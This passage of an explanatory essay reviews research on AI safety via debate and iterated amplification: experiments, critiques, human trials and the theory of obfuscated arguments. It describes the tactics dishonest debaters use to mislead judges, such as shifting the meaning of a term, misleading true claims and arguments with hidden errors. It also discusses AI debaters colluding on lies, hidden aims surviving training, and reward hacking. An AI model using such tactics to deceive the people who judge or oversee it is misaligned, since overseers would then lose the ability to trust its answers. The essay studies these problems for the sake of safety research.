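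They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest player won:

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar commits in advance | Honest wins, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped the honest player a lot, especially with four pixels. A liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which pixels appear, then pick whichever wrong digit fits them best. Commitment also tells the honest player which lie to refute. Something similar should apply to debates in language, where a debater who can keep changing the story is much harder to refute.

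In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. With commitment, the difference shrank to about three percentage points.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it was fairly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably helped the liar, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have a white stroke.

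The experiment supports the central claim in one very simple setting. Irving and colleagues explained the result in their announcement by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. That is plausible for digits, but the evidence on a disputed policy question may not favour the truth in the same way.

Several features of the game also made honesty easier than it would be in a real debate. Every pixel was genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show, whereas a debater using language can invent facts. The judge had no opinions about the image before the game began. Most people could have read the digits at a glance, and the debaters' only advantage was that they could see more than the judge, but the proposal is meant for debaters who can reason better than the judge.

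The rise from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent. In a debate, a player who knows the answer deliberately picks half of the pixels, which could help the judge even without an opponent.

The experiment used tree search instead of learning, so it provided no evidence about whether training finds an equilibrium. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that a researcher named Kovařík soon showed how to use debate to train an image classifier. Work on training language models to debate, such as that of Kenton and colleagues, came years later.

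### What worried the proposal's own inventors

Irving and colleagues devoted more of their paper to ways debate could fail than to reasons for optimism. Their first worry was that judges might already believe something false. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call belief bias, is to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion instead of by its logic.

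"AI safety via debate" argues that the PSPACE theorem implies some threshold of judging ability, above which only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. The paper leaves open whether people are above that threshold and offers no way to measure how far a judge is from it. The inference is also rather loose, because the theorem assumes a judge who never errs, and people often do.

They did suggest remedies in case people turn out to be poor judges, such as taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Later trials suggest that both the worry and the remedies were reasonable. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive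 Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. They used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so padding that wasn't selected this way might have a smaller effect.

A second worry was whether people could follow the debates. Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single logical step full of unfamiliar terms. The judge might still be able to check that step. For instance, if both debaters accept that all forgetful functors are unique, the judge can apply that rule without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy and asked whether a debater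 could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

Some questions also don't narrow to one point, because a good answer may depend on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater could summarise how the pieces combine and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when they combine by simple addition, as the prime counts do, but the paper leaves open whether it works in general.

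Training could go wrong even with excellent judges. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, lose the ability to catch them. One debater could then start lying again and win for a while. Self-play had succeeded in Go despite such risks, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that it would converge. They also acknowledged that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. If both debaters were rewarded for honesty, they could collude on a consistent set of lies, so the design relies on each having an incentive to expose the other.

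A model may also need more capacity to win debates about a question than to answer it, and debate training uses more computation than direct training. A company might therefore choose a cheaper, less safe method.

Some of these failures would be easy to notice. For example, researchers can detect whether judges keep changing their minds until the last statement by asking for their opinion after each turn. A successful lie is much harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer. Debaters should therefore be able to win by arguing that a question is too hard to settle, but debate becomes useless if that works too often.

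### Which claims anyone could test in 2018

The theorem was the only claim that could be settled completely in 2018, and it depends the least on how people and trained models behave.

| Claim | What a test needs | Testable in 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| Best play solves any PSPACE problem with a fast, error-free judge | A mathematical proof | Yes; the paper contains the proof |
| Debaters who see more than the judge can make the judge more accurate | Hidden information and players who choose well what to reveal | Yes, for handwritten digits |
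| Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Debaters who can argue well for true and false answers to questions the judge can't answer alone | Only on toy tasks or with people as debaters |
| Human judges are good enough | People with real prior beliefs, facing strong arguments for false answers | Partly, with people as debaters |
| Debaters are honest at equilibrium | Debaters close to best play who can choose their own answers, and questions with known answers | Only in very small games |
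| Training finds an equilibrium and stays there | Models that can argue in language and improve through self-play | Not in language |
| Debate costs no capability | Two comparable models capable of demanding work, one trained through debate and one without it | No |

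## What amplification claimed and what each claim needed

Iterated amplification relies on a person to split hard questions into parts that the current model can already answer, whereas debate relies on an opponent to expose wrong answers. Amplification's central claim is that people can keep doing this with each improved model, until the model answers questions that nobody could answer or judge alone.

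### Christiano's early posts

It is hard to say exactly what a very capable AI should do. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) suggested instead describing a procedure that turns any system into a somewhat better one. The procedure can use far more time and computing power than the original system, as long as the results improve.

In the post's example, a system can't answer the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water and how much sugar does. The system gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

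One can then repeat the procedure on the improved system. Christiano used "obstruction" to mean a level of ability that this process can't get past. Suppose the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and the only workers are copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day. There may not be time for any one copy to understand relativity. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still need to write correct sentences about the theory. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

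In the post, Christiano recommended studying amplification with people first and doubted that it was a good topic for machine learning researchers. To make the proposal precise, he also wrote *alba*, a program that ran an early version of the scheme with mocked-up AI abilities. In its notes, he warned of several "deal-breaking problems". A year later, he thought that researchers could study amplification with existing machine learning.

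### The training loop

The October 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method with four parts:

- **H** is the person, who splits questions and combines answers.
- **X** is the model in training, which starts by answering at random.
- **Amplify(X)** is H working with several copies of X. H asks X a series of subquestions, reads the replies and decides on an answer.
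- **H′** is a second model that learns to imitate H, so that the person doesn't have to help with every training example.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
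4. X trains on the questions and answers from step 3 and learns to give each answer in one go.

At first X's replies are useless, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. Amplify(X) always remains slightly more capable than X. H′ must also keep learning, because X's replies change as it improves.

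If every question led to two subquestions, then after twenty levels of splitting, the bottom level alone would need more than a million copies of the person. Each round of training involves only one level of splitting, so nobody has to assemble such a team. If all goes well, X eventually approximates the team's answers by itself.

X may use a completely different method from H's to reach those answers. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that once X is trained, nobody can check its answers by following H's steps.

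### A worked example

One of the paper's tasks uses permutations, which are rules for rearranging a set of items. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and a rule σ that moves each number to the next one in this loop:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

The question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications of the rule. H can look up a single application and knows that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, so

σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1)))

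1. H asks X where 1 goes after six applications, and X replies 3.
2. H asks X where 3 goes after six applications, and X replies 8.
3. H looks up where 8 goes next and answers 5.

X can handle six applications because H split that question into 3 + 3 in an earlier round, and H can work out three applications by looking them up one at a time. Once X can answer questions about 13 applications directly, H can use it to answer questions about 26 or 27.

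Suppose X had wrongly replied 2 in the first step. Even if X had made no further mistakes, H would have answered 7 instead of 5, and X would have trained on the wrong answer. Nothing in this way of splitting the question would have revealed the error.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares amplification to the training of DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves. Before each move, the program runs a 1,600-step search that uses these suggestions to look ahead and usually finds a better move. The network then trains to predict the move the search chose. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network a better target. In amplification, X corresponds to the network and Amplify(X) to the search.

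The important difference from AlphaGo Zero is that amplification has no outside reward. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero's training gets a correct result even when both players are terrible. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines replies. A comment under Christiano's post concedes that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gives this as part of the motivation for the experiments that followed.

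*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out another limit of the comparison. People usually judge a Go program on a single scale, how often it wins. An AI assistant could become more capable while becoming less inclined to do what people want, and success at Go provides no evidence about whether that would happen.

### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

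Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. A hand-written program played the part of H.

| Task | Question for X | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item go after up to 63 applications of a rule? | Apply the rule half as many times, twice, and once more if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | Find the two values it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
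| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Find a point nearer the label and ask the same question there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

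The tasks started small and grew each time X reached 85% accuracy on its training examples. For comparison, the researchers trained a model in the ordinary way on correct answers.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the ordinary model, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary model needed tens of millions of correct answers, far more than an expert could supply. Amplification needed only thousands of calls to the program, because H′ only had to learn how to split questions and combine answers. H′ and X then produced the rest of the training data.

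This tested whether training would be stable. X learned from a target that depended on X's own answers, with no outside reward to correct it. The process could easily have settled on nonsense, but it didn't, at least on these tasks.

The experiment couldn't test whether people can split hard questions, because the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to split. They acknowledged that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The program also never made a mistake, and every fact it looked up was correct. With realistic tasks, they wrote, "modeling H [the human] might require (for example) a high-quality language model", which nobody had in 2018.

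Two other simplifications matter for later versions of the method. X has to practise on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, which was easy to arrange for permutations but would be much harder for economic policy. X also learned by imitation, whereas Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would train X to maximise a reward based on Amplify(X)'s judgments, which would be open to reward hacking.

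### The decomposition assumption

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the public announcement of the paper, says that people must be able to identify smaller parts within a given part of a task and do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts might be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

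Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for optimism. Splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies of X working together do even 10% better than one, X can learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit teamwork. Companies and governments often achieve far more than individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of X shouldn't have.

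However, an improvement in one round doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next. Amplification might work well for several rounds and then reach one of Christiano's obstructions. The paper's reasons for optimism mostly concern a single round, but answering questions beyond human ability would require many rounds.

Some skills are also hard to split into smaller steps. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the plan, gives translation as an example. A fluent speaker often knows that a phrase sounds right without being able to explain why. The FAQ suggests that the system may sometimes have to rely on an observed pattern without breaking it down. That may produce good translations, but people would have no smaller steps to check.

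### Do mistakes and bad aims build up?

In May 2018, five months before the paper appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a long critique of Christiano's proposal, along with Christiano's replies. Much of the exchange concerned what happens when an AI learns from a group of imperfect copies of an earlier AI.

Ordinary mistakes are the simplest case. In the permutation task, each answer depends on two answers from the level below. Suppose X is wrong 1% of the time on questions about two or three applications of the permutation, mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the result wrong. Even if X imitates Amplify(X) perfectly, its error rate will be about 2% for four to seven applications, 4% for eight to fifteen, 8% for sixteen to thirty-one and 15% for thirty-two to sixty-three. Christiano and colleagues did see accuracy fall slightly at each level, but X still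 learned the task.

Christiano had worried about this since 2016 and proposed having several copies answer each question and compare their answers. If three copies are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Voting is also harder when a question has many acceptable answers, since three good answers may all be different.

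Yudkowsky was more concerned about aims. Good people could carry out the individual steps of a computer program without knowing what it was for, and their good intentions would then have no effect on what the program did. In the FAQ's more ordinary example, one group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views to raise YouTube's revenue. Another group, which doesn't know the purpose, does this by counting every view three times.

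Christiano replied that bad aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, so the plan was to start with weak agents that don't do anything of that kind, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. This is a reasonable goal but not yet a method, and two months later the FAQ still listed combining agents safely as an open problem.

They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too, but doubted that anyone could build one safely. An AI able to imitate people that closely would already be very powerful. A less exact imitation might have flaws that people couldn't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also secretly makes the computer's memory transmit phone signals, which nobody would discover by checking the solved cubes.

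Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said the plan didn't depend on it. A more capable overseer would inspect the weaker model's internal workings for harmful intentions, and other techniques would look for situations in which the model might behave badly. Christiano considered both problems hard and said the plan would be largely doomed if either proved impossible to solve, so he didn't think amplification could make an AI safe by itself.

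### Can weak steps add up to strong thought?

Yudkowsky also asked how the system could come up with a difficult new idea. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He doubted that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, except by mechanically running a more intelligent program that none of them understood. In that case, their good intentions would again have no influence on the result.

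The FAQ makes the opposite case with a chain of estimates. A person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic might prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If each 20-point drop in IQ makes the proof take 100 times as long, a person with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. Amplification tries to provide the equivalent of all that thinking time. But these numbers are guesses, and the argument depends on a single thinker who remembers everything they have learned, while the workers in Yudkowsky's example start again every day.

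One solution is to give the workers a shared memory. The FAQ compares them to ants in a colony, which together achieve things that no individual ant understands. This might make the group capable enough, but it is the arrangement that worried Yudkowsky, because no worker would know what the whole system was doing. Proposals to make the group more capable therefore need to explain how its members can still oversee the result.

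In a later discussion under the FAQ, Yudkowsky argued that much of human intelligence isn't verbal. Someone who can talk sensibly about Go but can't get better by playing it lacks an important ability, and a written record of reasoning doesn't capture that ability. This is a serious difficulty for any method that relies on people writing down subquestions.

Christiano accepted that most of these difficulties were real but thought other approaches to alignment faced many of them too. Yudkowsky did not believe the scheme would work, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. In Laudan's terms, Yudkowsky rejected amplification as a solution but strongly supported pursuing it.

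### What could have tested the objections

Christiano responded to the question about difficult ideas by proposing an experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which the two of them would make different predictions. These tests didn't need AI, because people could play the part of the copies. Ought, a nonprofit research group, was already gathering evidence on this approach, known as factored cognition. A failure would be hard to interpret, however, because the participants might have had too little time or practice.

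Researchers could have used the 2018 software to study how ordinary mistakes build up, by making a known share of X's replies wrong and measuring whether voting or consistency checks stopped the errors from spreading. The program for the shortest-path task already included some checks of this kind. For example, it gave no distance if X's suggested first step wasn't connected to the starting point.

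*Machine Learning Projects for IDA* proposed testing amplification on high school mathematics, which falls between toy problems and real questions. IDA stands for "iterated distillation and amplification", another name for the method. The test would compare a model that learned to split up problems with one trained in the ordinary way. Because the problems have known answers, researchers could tell whether splitting them had helped.

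Testing amplification on open-ended questions required a language model good enough to imitate how a person splits a question and weighs the replies. To test whether bad aims spread, researchers would also have to put a known hidden aim into one model, train several generations from it, and check whether the aim survived or the overseers caught it. The models of 2018 were too limited for this test to provide much evidence about an AI trying to avoid detection.

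## Using people in place of the models

Many doubts about debate and amplification concern people, who may be unable to tell a sound argument from a misleading one or to split a hard question into easy parts. Researchers could study both problems straight away by having people play the AI as well as the overseer, but they needed a capable model to test for hidden aims.

### The case for all-human debates

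Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate can fail either because models debate badly or because people judge badly. Studying the first problem required better machine learning, but researchers could already study the second through social science experiments in which two people argue in front of a third.

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It should lead to better answers if the judge gives up a prejudice when somebody points it out, but could lead to worse ones if the judge enjoys having the prejudice confirmed, because debaters will learn to exploit it. They expected a threshold of judging ability, as described in the 2018 paper, but admitted it might differ from question to question. They also hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters"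 who predict world events better than many professionals.

Good test questions are hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The full argument must be too long to write out, or one debater could prove the answer. The judge also needs something to check, so a question about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would not work.

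In an early prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because people struggle to invent details quickly, though an AI might not.

Other debates were between experts. In one, about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the liar.

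Irving and Askell worried most that a trial with human debaters would make debate look sound when it wasn't. Experts practise telling the truth and may be poor liars, so the honest debater might win only because the liar lacked skill. Irving and Askell found a trial in which debate failed easier to believe, because they expected alignment to become harder as AI systems improved.

### The tricks that dishonest debaters found

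An OpenAI team ran such debates in late 2019. At first, debaters wrote short free-form statements, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers. The team then worried that these workers would rush, so it switched to better judges who could question the debaters. But Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* that the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

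The team's target was for judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. A small statistical advantage for honesty would not have been enough, because under the theory honest debaters should have a systematic one.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Staff and contractors played the debaters, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The debaters and the judge saw the same puzzle, but the debaters had the advantage of understanding it. This is a capability gap, as opposed to an information gap, in which the debaters can see a text or picture that the judge can't.

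The team looked for ways to cheat, changed the rules to stop them, and looked again. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, could list many problems and remedies, including these:

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
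| Make claims that are each true but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support as a whole |
| Use a vague term and change its meaning under attack | Cross-examination |
| Raise the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

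Vague language was especially hard to deal with. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together do not. If the opponent questioned the increase, the debater could say that "iceberg" meant the ice alone, and if the opponent questioned the spill, that it meant the ice and air together. The honest debater had too few words to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the subject.

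Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the other debater, saved when that debater made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked later, so it can't choose the meaning of the claim that would defend that step. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

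Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate one. Human debaters could go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer the question.

Many online workers were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Any success would therefore have applied only to careful judges who were weak at physics.

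These trials were closer to product testing than to a controlled experiment. The team kept changing the rules and mostly tested them internally, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. But the trials showed that honesty has no automatic advantage in an open-ended argument about a subject the judge doesn't understand. The team also found, but had no remedy for, obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that both sides know is there but neither can efficiently locate.

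### Splitting questions among strangers

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions that separate workers answer with little context. Amplification depends on it, and Ought began testing it with people in 2018.

In one set of trials, seven to ten volunteers from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Ought found that a group needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes. Each session lasted only an hour, so the volunteers finished few questions.

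In another set of trials, people worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles, each passing their notes and code to the next person after ten minutes. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. However, the average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work, and some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone. Ought regarded both sets as practice in running such experiments and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that the early trials were small and relied on people who knew the research, and said larger ones were necessary.

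A later trial asked whether people could check an argument one step at a time, which is called factored evaluation. Ought (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
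4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged every step.
5. The claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments for 24 true and 25 false claims. With the best settings for combining judgments, the method accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Other settings gave 59% or 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Arguments with two levels did not do clearly better than arguments with one, although amplification depends on extra levels improving the results.

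The main problem was that participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, partly because they lacked context, even though most arguments had only about one to five steps. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The critic was quoted calling them "kids" and "brats", but meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The clues to their age were scattered across the review, so the second expert couldn't find a short quotation to correct the claim.

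Ought wanted to move on to five-level arguments and to claims about collections of books, but it reported no larger trials with people. Instead it built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Ought had always meant to use machine learning to support people's reasoning, and it admitted in an early update that it had not made clear how much it was a research lab and how much it was aiming at a product. Once language models could answer small questions themselves, Ought could try decomposition on useful work without paying several people to judge each step.

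### Arguments about short stories

In a 2022 study, Parrish and colleagues at New York University tested debate on a larger scale, using difficult questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers wrote the arguments, and 194 online workers acted as judges, with 90 seconds to look at each story. The judges were no more accurate when they saw arguments with quotations than when they saw quotations alone. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

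In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals to test whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them. They also hired better judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

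Michael and colleagues then changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, only the passages that debaters quoted. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debate team. For comparison, some judges heard only a consultant. Judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
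| Skilled people | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point gap for people was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

GPT-4 did relatively well as a consultant because its lies were unconvincing. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, perhaps because they could easily spot its lies but doubted its honest answers. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence, often repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent. These results are weak evidence about whether debate would help with an AI that could lie well.

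The judges' access to the story probably explains better than the length of the debates why this study succeeded where the others had failed. Parrish's judges could look at the story themselves and were already right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments, whereas Michael's judges began with almost no idea of the answer. Adding a second turn didn't help Parrish's judges, and when Arnesen and colleagues later trained models to debate similar stories, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

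The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish's group tested whether adding arguments to well-chosen quotations helped, while Michael's group tested whether two advisers were better than one. Michael's group didn't test quotations alone, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier ones.

### What do failures with people show?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that poor results like Ought's count against decomposition as a plan for alignment. Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as work on assembly lines and in competitive markets. But a general method for alignment has to split every problem, including the subproblems, and a single part that nobody can split may ruin the whole effort. Wentworth also thought that the long history of people trying to divide up work provides far more evidence than a few new experiments could.

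Defenders of decomposition reply that small human teams can't reach the scale the proposal assumes, which may be a tree of a million or more workers. A dozen volunteers who haven't read a textbook shouldn't be expected to solve one of its hard exercises in an hour. Ought expected to need shortcuts, such as reusing earlier answers and automating routine steps. It also chose trials in which success would be informative but failure wouldn't prove the idea wrong.

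This reply largely answers the objection from the relay result, since 70 minutes per puzzle was very little. It is less convincing about the film reviews. A larger tree might make each step simpler, as Ought hoped, but it also contains more steps, and under Ought's rule one wrong verdict was enough to reject a true claim. If people can't agree on arguments with five steps, defenders need evidence that smaller steps would produce agreement. Dismissing failures because the teams were small also means that successes by small teams can't show much about a tree with a million workers.

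Wentworth's historical evidence is relevant but hard to apply. Colleagues in a company have different skills and interests, while copies of one model would have the same ones. On the other hand, colleagues usually know what the project is for, unlike workers in a strict version of factored cognition.

### What a trial with people can settle

Trials with people are good at exposing bad rules. If a person can fool careful judges under some debate format, a more capable AI probably can too, and researchers can learn this without training a model. But they have to check that the honest side argued well before blaming the rules for a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the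 other.

Honest wins are weaker evidence. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a winning dishonest strategy. A trial with people also can't show whether training would lead a model to argue honestly, because people already have habits and scruples that a model may lack.

Irving and Askell expected comparisons between methods to carry over from people to AI better than absolute scores would, and they were right for questions about stories the judge could not read. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate between models also beat consultancy, and in the training experiments by Arnesen and colleagues judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled. But later that year, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that DeepMind researchers had found no benefit from debate on exam questions where the debaters had no hidden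 text and the judge was a weaker model.

Nobody could have predicted that failure from the story trials, because the debaters' whole advantage there came from the hidden text. OpenAI's 2019 physics trials came closer to it. In those trials too, the debaters and judge saw the same question, and debate was much harder to get working. The judges and rules differed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the source of the debaters' advantage matters more than whether the debaters are human.

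Another prediction did less well. Michael and colleagues suggested that better advisers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, but they had compared only two kinds of adviser, GPT-4 and skilled people, which is too few to establish a trend. Khan and colleagues saw this pattern in models, but according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue for a single turn, however, judges became more accurate as consultants improved.

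Results about human judges may not hold for the models that increasingly replace them. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not weaker models. If a developer plans to use a model as the judge, trials with people can still test the rules of the debate, but the developer has to test the judge separately.

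## What proofs could settle without capable models

OpenAI tried several rules with human debaters, but none of them stopped the dishonest side from using obfuscated arguments, which contain errors that neither side can efficiently locate. Whether any debate format can handle such arguments is largely a mathematical question, so theorists could work on it without waiting for better models.

### Errors that neither side can find

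Barnes and Christiano gave a simple example based on RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any:

- The honest debater runs the test and gives a step-by-step proof that the test is reliable.
- The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it.

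The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell could find the factors. The dishonest debater can insist that the proof of the test also contains a mistake somewhere. The judge hears two complicated arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side could probably win this debate by explaining that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics puzzles in their trials were harder because honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. Two honest arguments were less than half finished at 20 to 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

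A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its errors are. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will have enough false subclaims to defend it.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Developers with enough computing power to check every step wouldn't need a debate. They could have both debaters write out their whole arguments, and could train a model to look for flaws in them as a person would.

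Amplification has the same weakness because it also relies on a large tree of small steps that nobody examines in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that both methods may work only for arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. But that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, they wrote, people could trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can make random choices. This means the debater must be able to produce a proof short enough to check.

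### Doubly-efficient debate

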